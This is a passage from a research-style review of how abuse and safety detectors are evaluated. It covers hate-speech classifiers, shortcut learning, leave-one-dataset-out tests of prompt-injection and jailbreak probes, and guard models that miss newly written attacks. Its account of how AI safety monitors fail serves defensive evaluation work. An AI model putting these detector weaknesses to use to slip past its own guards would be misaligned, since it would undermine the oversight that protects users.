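The detector still missed most sexist and racist tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute much of this to the labels, since the Wikipedia project had asked people to mark comments rude enough to drive someone out of a conversation, not attacks on women or minorities. But the overall macro-F1 on tweets was about 0.90, because most of the abusive tweets in the test were general insults, and the detector caught 94% of those.

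### Keywords, identity terms and dialect

Slurs and swear words are real signs of abuse, but their reliability depends on how a team collected its data. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked three datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. Davidson's dataset came from a search for slurs, and 99% of its tweets contain a listed word, including 96% of the harmless ones. In Founta's dataset, a listed word appears in 87% of offensive tweets but only 8% of normal ones, which makes it a strong predictor of the label there.

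Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification, on each dataset. On all three, it tended to label abuse that contained no listed word as harmless. It also flagged harmless uses of listed words, most often after training on Founta's tweets and least often after training on Davidson's, which include thousands of such uses. This ordering is good evidence for the mechanism, because the model relied on keywords most where they predicted the labels best.

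Detectors can also learn to treat the names of social groups as signs of abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that Dixon and others found that Google's comment-scoring service Perspective gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". Perspective's training comments had often used "gay" as an insult. Wiegand and colleagues found that almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in Warner's dataset were in abusive posts. A detector that learns this shortcut will flag posts in which the people it should protect describe themselves.

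Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect of dialect. They trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and applied it to two large collections of other tweets, one by users whose language resembled African-American English and one by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labelled 17.3% of tweets in the first collection offensive and 6.5% in the second. Across the abusive categories, the rate was usually 1.1 to 2.7 times as high in the first collection. For racism, however, one classifier flagged tweets half as often in the first collection, and another showed no significant difference.

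Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the ratios do not measure false positives directly. The groups might use abusive language at different rates. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same potentially offensive word. The difference shrank in most cases but did not disappear. The collectors' search terms and the annotators' judgements could both have caused the difference, since a slur used among friends can look like abuse to an outsider, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

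### How far scores fall between datasets

In the cross-dataset studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, macro-F1 most often fell by 20 to 40 points when researchers applied a detector to a dataset other than the one it was trained on. If the second dataset is harder, even a detector trained on it will score lower, so the drop overstates the effect of changing datasets. A fairer measure compares two detectors on the second dataset, one trained on that dataset and one trained on another. By this measure, the detectors in Yin and Zubiaga's own experiment lost 9 to 29 points.

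Later studies also found large but very uneven losses. *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification* (Dmonte, Arya and colleagues, 2024) trained BERT on seven of eight datasets, drawn from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites, and tested it on the eighth. Macro-F1 was 3 to 55 points lower than when BERT was trained on the eighth dataset itself, with a median loss of about 21. In the worst case, training on the seven datasets gave 0.38, while training only on OLID, which covers many kinds of offensive language, gave 0.69. Adding data does not help much when the new data contain shortcuts of their own.

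Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, asked whether changing the dataset or changing the language reduces a detector's performance more. They trained a detector on English tweets and tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. They attributed the loss in English to the change of dataset, and any further loss in French or Arabic to the change of language. The change of dataset accounted for far more of the loss. This separation is imperfect because only 12% of the English test posts were harmless, compared with 20% of the French and 27% of the Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance mattered more than how closely the languages were related.

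*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that cross-dataset performance improved with model size. For the largest model tested, training only a simple classifier on top, instead of adjusting the whole model, lowered scores by less than 2 points within a dataset but by up to 7 points between datasets. A test on one dataset would have made the simpler method look almost as good. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) still described poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors. Its best detectors, trained on synthetic posts written in the voices of invented people, had F1 scores above 70% on three of four benchmarks.

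Some detectors overfit more than others. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on a representative day of Twitter posts and found that Perspective often beat academic models that had outscored it on standard datasets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) recommends that people building new datasets start from a random sample, limit each user's contribution, and check whether particular topics or words are associated with one label.

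### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The same problem has reappeared in detectors that protect AI models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful help, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The harmless ones include everyday questions and business emails from the energy company Enron.

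Each dataset has its own recognisable form. Every attack in Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, comes with the same system prompt, which contains the password "LIGHTHOUSE". Every attack in LLMail is formatted as an e-mail with a subject and a body. A detector could learn either pattern instead of the attack.

Fomin's detectors are linear probes. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that labels the prompt from those numbers. Fomin first evaluated the probes by five-fold cross-validation. This method divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing.

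For comparison, he used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), an established method in research on other kinds of distribution shift. Let *D*₁ to *D*ₖ be the datasets, let *f*₋ᵢ be a detector trained on all of them except *D*ᵢ, and let *M* be a score such as accuracy. Then

LODOᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ).

The calculation runs once for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, so his results cover 17.

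With activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when he left datasets out. This means the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models from three families, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets have official test sets, so they can be compared individually. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

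| Dataset | Content | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
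| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

For Enron, the fall means the probe flagged 17.4% of ordinary business e-mails instead of 0.8%. A likely reason is that, without Enron, much of the e-mail left in the training data carried attacks. The failures also varied with the underlying language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

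Some of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin pooled the results. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so he combined scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But AUC also varied widely without pooling. On the six datasets with both classes, it ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in e-mails, code and tables.

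Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so a probe trained without it has few examples of that attack to learn from and can score poorly on it even if it learned no shortcuts. Scores can also be too high when similar datasets stay in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of these requests, but when he left out both, it caught only 44.6%. A leave-one-dataset-out score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a probe will perform in a live service, and Fomin warns of both errors.

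### Which features depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. The probe gives each feature a weight. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset *i*. The retention of the feature is

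*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ).

The minimum corresponds to the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data and 0.1 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.05. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset was responsible for the weight. A negative retention means that removing a dataset changed the weight's sign, so the feature counted as evidence for the other label.

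Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (14 features), and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it ranged from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have passed a simpler check, because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. One of these six had a retention of 0.03 when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

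A feature with low retention may still be related to abuse. For example, a feature that responds to requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, yet such requests are a real sign of an extraction attack. Retention does not distinguish this feature from one that responds to the word "LIGHTHOUSE". Mosscap accounts for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset, so the share of purely accidental cues may be lower than 28%.

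Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the original activations, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Part of this success is unsurprising, since password attacks and cooking questions differ in content as well as form. Still, the result shows that the information a detector needs for a shortcut is easy to extract.

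Fomin tried seven standard repairs, and none came close to closing the gap. Their effect on overall results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

| Repair | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
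| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Deleting the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second repair raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin infers that the activations that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting the dataset activations also damages the attack activations.

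He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 from the Llama probe changed its average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. The evidence that scores fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they fall.

### Datasets with only one class

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless prompts. In these, the dataset determines the label, so the benchmark's artificial construction could explain the whole result. To address this, Fomin looks only at the six datasets with both classes. He reports an average fall of 12.5 points on five of them, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, and 41.1 points when he includes the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious.

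The second figure does not fit the main experiment. The probe still classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly in that experiment, so its accuracy on that dataset cannot have fallen by more than 36.9 points, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. Fomin may have retrained the probe on only the mixed datasets, but he does not say so. If he did, the 12.5 points are strong evidence that the gap does not depend on one-class datasets. If he only restricted the test, the probe could still have learned its shortcuts from the one-class datasets during training. Either way, a probe can do much worse on a new dataset that contains both attacks and harmless prompts.

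Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and he argues that existing guard models do not cover attacks on agents. He therefore stands to benefit from poor results for rival products. But his main finding concerns his own probes, the datasets are public, and he released the code. He also reports comparisons that his probe lost. When both detectors were set to flag 0.4% of harmless prompts, Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and his probe caught 20.4%.

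Other developers have found similar failures. An early version of GuardNet had a high F1 on data like its training data but only 0.46 on a dataset that Neves and colleagues had held out. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks. Its diagnostic checks include leave-one-dataset-out testing, but its headline scores come from random splits.

Records of AI agents at work also contain shortcuts, such as tool names, session length and tags that identify the source. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) recommends holding out whole groups of related records and editing suspicious cues while leaving safety-relevant content intact. If such an edit changes the detector's answer, the detector was relying on the cue.

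### How common these faults are

Two reviews suggest that these problems are widespread. In one, Arp and colleagues examined 30 security papers and found sampling bias, a mismatch between the collected data and the real world, at least partly present in 90% of them. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults they looked for. They also demonstrated the effect with Android malware data in which most of the harmless apps came from Google's store and most of the malicious ones from Chinese app markets, so the address "play.google.com" became one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

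Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, surveyed 248 well-cited papers on detecting misinformation and examined subsets of them in detail. They found that the datasets often did not represent the material that online services face, and that evaluation was often not independent of training. Because the papers were well cited, they may not reflect the field as a whole, but other researchers are also more likely to copy their methods. Xiao and Mayer also replicated three representative studies and concluded that fully automated methods had limited success in detecting misinformation written by people.

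## Tests on new prompts, later data and real traffic

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a detector performs on a source absent from its training data, but it uses only existing datasets. Evaluators can go further by writing new prompts, testing on later data, building small tests of one behaviour, or labelling a random sample of real posts. Scores on these tests are often lower than on the benchmark. The benchmark score may have overstated the detector's performance, but the new test may also contain harder items, a different share of abuse or doubtful labels. Published comparisons often don't separate these causes.

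### Newly written prompts

A prompt written today cannot be in the training data of a detector released last month, so testing with new prompts rules out memorised answers even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

Richard Young used this method in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. He tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young gives separate results for nine of the models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points.

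These falls in accuracy are a poor measure of how much abuse the models missed, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. About 93% of the new prompts are harmful (135 of 145), compared with 62% of the public ones (800 of 1,300). A guard model that labelled everything safe would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones. Its accuracy would fall by 32 points, even though it missed every harmful prompt in both sets.

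Recall allows a fairer comparison, and we can work it out from the published tables. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only ten of the new prompts were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. The other 718 to 728 harmful prompts it flagged must be among the 800 harmful public prompts. The same calculation works for seven other models.

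| Model | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
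| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The table omits WildGuard-7B, whose published figures do not add up to its published total.

Qwen3Guard's accuracy still falls after the recalculation, because it caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall almost disappears, because it caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy was higher on the public set almost entirely because it passes 97% of harmless prompts, and that set has a far larger share of them.

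Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap, may work better than Qwen3Guard in real use. Granite-Guardian caught more of the new attacks, but it correctly classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 91.2% for Qwen3Guard.

The study's source table is also inconsistent. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, because they list 610 harmless prompts while the total lists 510. The recalculation uses 510, which fits the published percentages for all eight models in the table.

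The labels of the new prompts are a more serious concern. The study's author wrote the prompts himself and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks he expected to succeed. He withheld the detailed templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can judge only the printed examples, some of which are not clearly harmful. One is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another is a plea for a refund after the return deadline. He counts both kinds of prompt as harmful, but a guard model trained to find dangerous content could reasonably pass them.

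Doubtful labels probably do not explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall. Even if all 30 prompts in the three groups with the weakest examples were harmless and the model had passed every one, it would have caught only 37% to 47% of the other 105. But the largest remaining group also contains debatable examples, so the true recall could be higher.

Some of the errors may not be missed detections. Every error on a harmful prompt should be a miss, yet in one group the models had an error rate of 96.8% and a miss rate of 87.3%. The difference probably consists of replies that Young's software could not read as a label. He found that 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A service that blocked every prompt without a valid label would stop these attacks, but it would also block some harmless users.

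Even a real fall in recall does not prove memorisation. To isolate memorisation, Young would have needed a third set of new prompts written in the style of the old ones, as Recht and colleagues had for their image benchmarks.

Some detectors score well on new prompts. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models and general language models, on 1,400 requests. For most kinds of harm, they wrote 30 requests themselves, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. They paraphrased the generated requests to remove traces of that model's style, which a detector could use as a shortcut. The best systems flagged 93% to 96% of the harmful requests. However, the test included only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests, which makes its labels more reliable than Young's but also makes it easier.

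Developers also write private test sets. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) report that many models exceed an F1 of 95% on several public benchmarks but score much lower on their company's own set. They conclude that the public benchmarks can hardly tell good detectors apart any more. Their own model came first on the company's set, with an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests. This ranking is less persuasive, because the model learned the company's safety policy in training, while most of its rivals only received it in a prompt.

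Ovalle and colleagues' public results also have a problem. They removed about 16% of the public items because two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, both judged that the original label conflicted with the policy. Both models were also among those tested, and they would probably have got the removed items wrong.

Removing old items from a benchmark takes less work than writing new ones, but it also changes the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that the model's training data overlapped with one category of jailbreaks in the benchmark S-Eval, on which the model had a recall of 0.996. Without that category, its recall on the benchmark fell only from 0.806 to 0.784. The paper notes that the exclusion also removed a whole family of attacks, so the remaining score measures something slightly different.

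### Later data

When evaluators split a dataset at random, they may train a detector on December's scams and test it on scams from the previous June. On a live service, the detector always faces scams newer than its training data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, studied this problem with 129,000 Android apps spanning over three years. Published malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99, but the researchers argued that such results were commonly inflated because the detectors had been trained on apps newer than those in the test and because the tests contained unrealistic proportions of malware.

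Their method imposes three conditions, which McFadden, Kan and colleagues, in *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, restate:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items must come from the same time. Otherwise a detector could separate scams from ordinary messages by their age, for example by the product names they mention.
- The share of harmful items in the test must be close to the share in real use.

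The evaluator then computes a score for each period and averages the scores over time. For a score *P* in *N* periods, the area under time is

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ [*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁] / 2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1.

If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods, its AUT is 0.7. A detector that stays at 0.7 throughout has the same AUT, so evaluations should report the score for each period alongside the AUT.

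A time-ordered test measures how much performance a detector loses on data newer than its training data, a loss that a random split hides. The test needs reliably dated data covering a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks lack such data, and that a single snapshot cannot reveal change over time, however it is split. A time-ordered test also cannot show whether a loss occurred because abusers changed their methods, ordinary users changed their habits, or the ratio of abusive to ordinary use shifted.

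In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to attacks on AI models. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

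These miss rates may be too low. The harmless requests came from one collection of chats and the jailbreaks from two others, so the detector could have learned to recognise the source. Many of the later jailbreaks may also have been old. For one of the two jailbreak collections, Piet and colleagues drew each day's jailbreaks in proportion to the votes they had received on a website, so a popular one could reappear for months. Retraining the detector on its own labels works only while attacks change gradually. If it misses an entirely new kind of attack, it will learn to treat that kind as harmless.

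Retraining helped less in two other studies. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Miss rates rose sharply as the training and test years grew further apart, and detectors trained on data from as recently as 2023 degraded within a year or two. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the original in relative terms, but their scores also fell. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also found that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

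Some detectors still perform well on later data. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) spent 17 months collecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They tested detectors only on pages newer than the training data. Criminals often build many sites from the same kit, so the researchers also deleted test pages that closely resembled a training page. The detectors still reached an average precision (an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve) above 98% on this test set, in which 46% of the pages were phishing.

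A detector can appear to get worse because the share of abuse in the data has changed. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most were worse at detecting hateful posts in later years. GPT-4o's F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But F1 depends on the share of hateful posts, which also fell.

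The results of another model, FLAN-T5-small, give an estimate of that share. Its F1 on the hateful class was zero every year, as it would be if the model labelled every post harmless. A model that does this has an F1 of 2*q* / (1 + *q*) on the harmless class, where *q* is the share of harmless posts. FLAN-T5-small's F1 on that class rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so hateful posts fell from about half the sample to about 29%.

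With these shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply a recall of about 81% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from about 31% to 36%. Even if both rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.64, so most of its apparent decline came from the change in the mix of posts. The rest came from wrongly flagging a larger share of harmless posts.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on the yearly posts with their rankings on four ordinary hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ran from −0.15 to −0.28. Their 90% confidence intervals all include zero, so models that do well on the benchmarks do not necessarily do worse on the yearly posts. But no interval extends above 0.24, which is good evidence that the rankings do not strongly agree.

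### Kinds of scam absent from training

Instead of waiting for new scams to appear, evaluators can simulate them by leaving a known type out of training. *ORACLE* (2026) describes a system that monitors how someone uses phone apps and tries to warn them before a scam succeeds. Its developers left out three of the scam types, including fake shopping and fake sales of items in online games. The hit rate fell from 64.2% on familiar types to 48.7% on the omitted ones, and the false alarm rate rose from 13.9% to 22.4%. Part of this decline in performance may be because the three types are harder to detect.

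Other detectors lost almost no performance. *ReDence* (2026), which uses an AI agent to investigate suspicious websites, had an F1 of 0.97 overall and 0.96 on five scam categories absent from its training data. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector that recognises deceptive web pages by their appearance. Its developers left ten scam campaigns out of the training data, one at a time, and each time the detector found at least 99% of the missing campaign's pages at a false positive rate of 1%.

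The *PP3D* test was easier in one respect. *ReDence* left whole categories out of the training data, but when *PP3D* left out one fake download page, other such pages could remain.

### Tests of one behaviour at a time

A test suite can reveal a specific weakness that an average score hides. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed people from civil society organisations, listed 29 behaviours that a hate speech detector should have, and wrote short test cases for each one. Developers call these functional tests, a term from software engineering. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a detector should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

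Many of the tests come in such contrasting pairs. One test might contain a hateful sentence, and its partner a post that quotes the sentence to condemn it. A detector that flags both is probably reacting to the words regardless of how the writer uses them. These errors might lower the score on an ordinary benchmark by only a fraction of a point, because few posts quote hate speech. Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in both the research models and the two commercial products they tested. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, usually with 27 tests per language.

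*Hatevolution* tests new vocabulary in a similar way. It replaces one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, which should not change the label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of cases. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label, but only because it gave every sentence the same one, so a test of consistency also needs a test of accuracy.

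Functional tests are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. If a detector fails on quoted hate speech, the developer knows what to repair. A detector that passes has handled some short, clear sentences written for the test, and may still fail on long, ambiguous or misspelled ones. The overall score also doesn't directly measure performance on a live service, because whoever writes the suite decides how many cases each behaviour gets, while on Twitter one behaviour might be a thousand times more common than another.

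### Random samples of real traffic

Labelling a random sample of real posts removes the evaluator's choice of topics, authors and proportions. *HateDay* sampled from nearly all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. It drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on the platform, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

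The researchers then tested publicly available detectors on these samples, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. They conclude that the usual evaluations greatly overestimate performance in real use.

Part of this difference arises because hate is rare in the random tweets. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on them, so the detectors' 9.4% is roughly 13 times better than chance. Dalton and colleagues measured the effect of rarity in phishing by running the same detector on samples from one benchmark with different shares of phishing pages. Its average precision fell from 0.98 when 24% of pages were phishing to 0.61 when 0.05% were. A simpler detector's fell from 0.96 to 0.22.

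*HateDay* also measures how well detectors rank tweets for review, which depends less on how common hate is. If moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets that the best detector scored highest, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful ones in most of the samples, but only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing 10% at random would find 10%. The detectors are therefore useful for deciding what moderators should read first, but far too imprecise to delete posts automatically. Even review would be expensive, since 10% of a day's English tweets is 5.1 million.

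The rarity of hateful tweets explains only part of the low scores. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. Detectors also did better where the groups targeted in academic datasets more closely matched those targeted on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. Political hate, for example, was often more common on Twitter than in the datasets. But this correlation comes from 12 samples that also differed in their share of hate. India had the largest share and the highest average precision, so differences in the share of hate may explain some of the correlation.

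Random sampling also requires a lot of labelling. The annotators assigned about 720,000 labels to find roughly 1,700 hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample contained only 31, so a measured recall of 80% there would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Markov and colleagues observed hateful content with threats in 0.017% of OpenAI's traffic. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 would contain three or four cases. The results also apply only to tweets from one day that Twitter had not already removed.

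Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test on private messages or a company's internal detectors. Companies can use their own traffic, as OpenAI did with user uploads. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams that adopt their guard model to set its thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because its false positive rate there may differ from the rate in the paper's tests.

### Hidden test sets

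Evaluators can keep new prompts useful for longer by not publishing them. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, does this in *AILuminate* (2025), which tests whether chatbots give dangerous answers. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Developers can request half of them for practice, while the other half stay confidential and determine the official grade.

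MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so comparing a chatbot's scores on the two sets can reveal overfitting to the practice prompts, just as comparing public and private scores can on Kaggle. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve that it can add to the official set to check for overfitting there.

The benchmark's detector is also secret. It is a group of language models, some of them guard models, that classifies each answer as dangerous or not. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their results, because a developer who knew could put the same detector in front of a chatbot and earn a perfect grade without making the chatbot itself safe.

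Keeping test prompts secret has limits. When MLCommons tests a chatbot over the internet, the company that runs the chatbot receives the prompts and could in principle record them. Hidden prompts can also be as unrepresentative as public ones. Any fixed test, even a hidden one, overstates how well a system will do against people who adapt to its defences.

The main drawback of secret test prompts is that outsiders cannot check the labels. Young's results could be recalculated because he published his tables, and the examples he printed raised doubts about his prompts. With *AILuminate*, outsiders have to trust both the official prompts and the secret detector, even though MLCommons considers the detector's mistakes the largest source of error it has observed. The detector tends to mark safe answers as dangerous. Publishing a sample is a partial remedy, and MLCommons has released a tenth of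 the practice prompts. If it chose them at random, the share of badly written or misclassified prompts among them is a fair estimate of the share in the hidden set, but they do not help anyone check the detector's decisions.

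## What a category error is

The tests described so far mainly measure whether a detector flags abusive items. Many detectors also identify the kind of abuse, and a detector makes a category error when it assigns an abusive item to the wrong category. It can make this error without flagging the item, for example when its highest score is for the wrong category but falls below the threshold for flagging.

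Whether a detector has assigned the right category depends on the taxonomy used, which is a list of categories with their definitions. An apparent error may therefore come from a mistake in the taxonomy, in the benchmark's labels or in the conversion from one taxonomy to another, and retraining the detector would not correct any of these.

### One threat, five faults

Suppose a man writes to his former girlfriend, "Send me $500 by Friday or everyone at your office gets your nudes." The message belongs in the platform's category for intimate-image abuse, which covers threats to share private sexual pictures without consent. In the simplest case, the detector flags it as fraud, perhaps because most demands for money in its training data came from scammers. The definitions are clear, but the detector has failed to apply them. More training examples of such threats would probably help.

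Now suppose the taxonomy contains only fraud, physical violence, hate and explicit sexual content. The sender deceives nobody, threatens no physical harm, attacks no social group and describes no sexual act, so a detector that follows the definitions exactly will let the message through. This is a coverage gap, and somebody has to add a category or widen an existing one to close it. Training cannot close it because the taxonomy has no correct label for the detector to learn.

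Some detectors can flag an item without assigning it a category. LionGuard 2, a text classifier that the Singapore government uses, has one output for "unsafe" and separate outputs for six kinds of harm. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared these outputs on about 43,000 texts. In about 4% of cases, the classifier flagged a text as unsafe although no category score reached its threshold. A moderator who receives such a text knows that it may be unsafe, but not which kind of harm it may contain.

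The threat may also break several rules. It is blackmail as well as intimate-image abuse, and it may be part of a campaign of harassment. A system that allows only one label per item discards the other correct ones. If the detector keeps "intimate-image abuse" and the benchmark keeps "harassment", the evaluator will count an error although both labels are right. LionGuard 2 and the classifier that Markov and colleagues built avoid this by allowing several labels. Evaluators then have to decide how much credit to give a detector that finds only some of them.

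A fourth possibility is that the detector is right and the benchmark is wrong. If an annotator has labelled the threat as fraud, a detector loses a point for assigning it to intimate-image abuse and gains one for repeating the annotator's mistake. Markov and colleagues kept finding mislabelled examples in their training data despite regular audits. To find more, they split the data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a random sample of the items where model and label disagreed, and relabelled all such items if more than 30% of the sample were mislabelled. This method finds occasional slips but is likely to miss a mistake that annotators make consistently, because both models will learn it.

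Finally, researchers who compare detectors with different taxonomies have to translate the labels. Let *A*(*x*) be the correct categories of item *x* in one taxonomy, *B*(*x*) its correct categories in another, and *m* the table that converts the first taxonomy into the second. The translation is right for *x* only if

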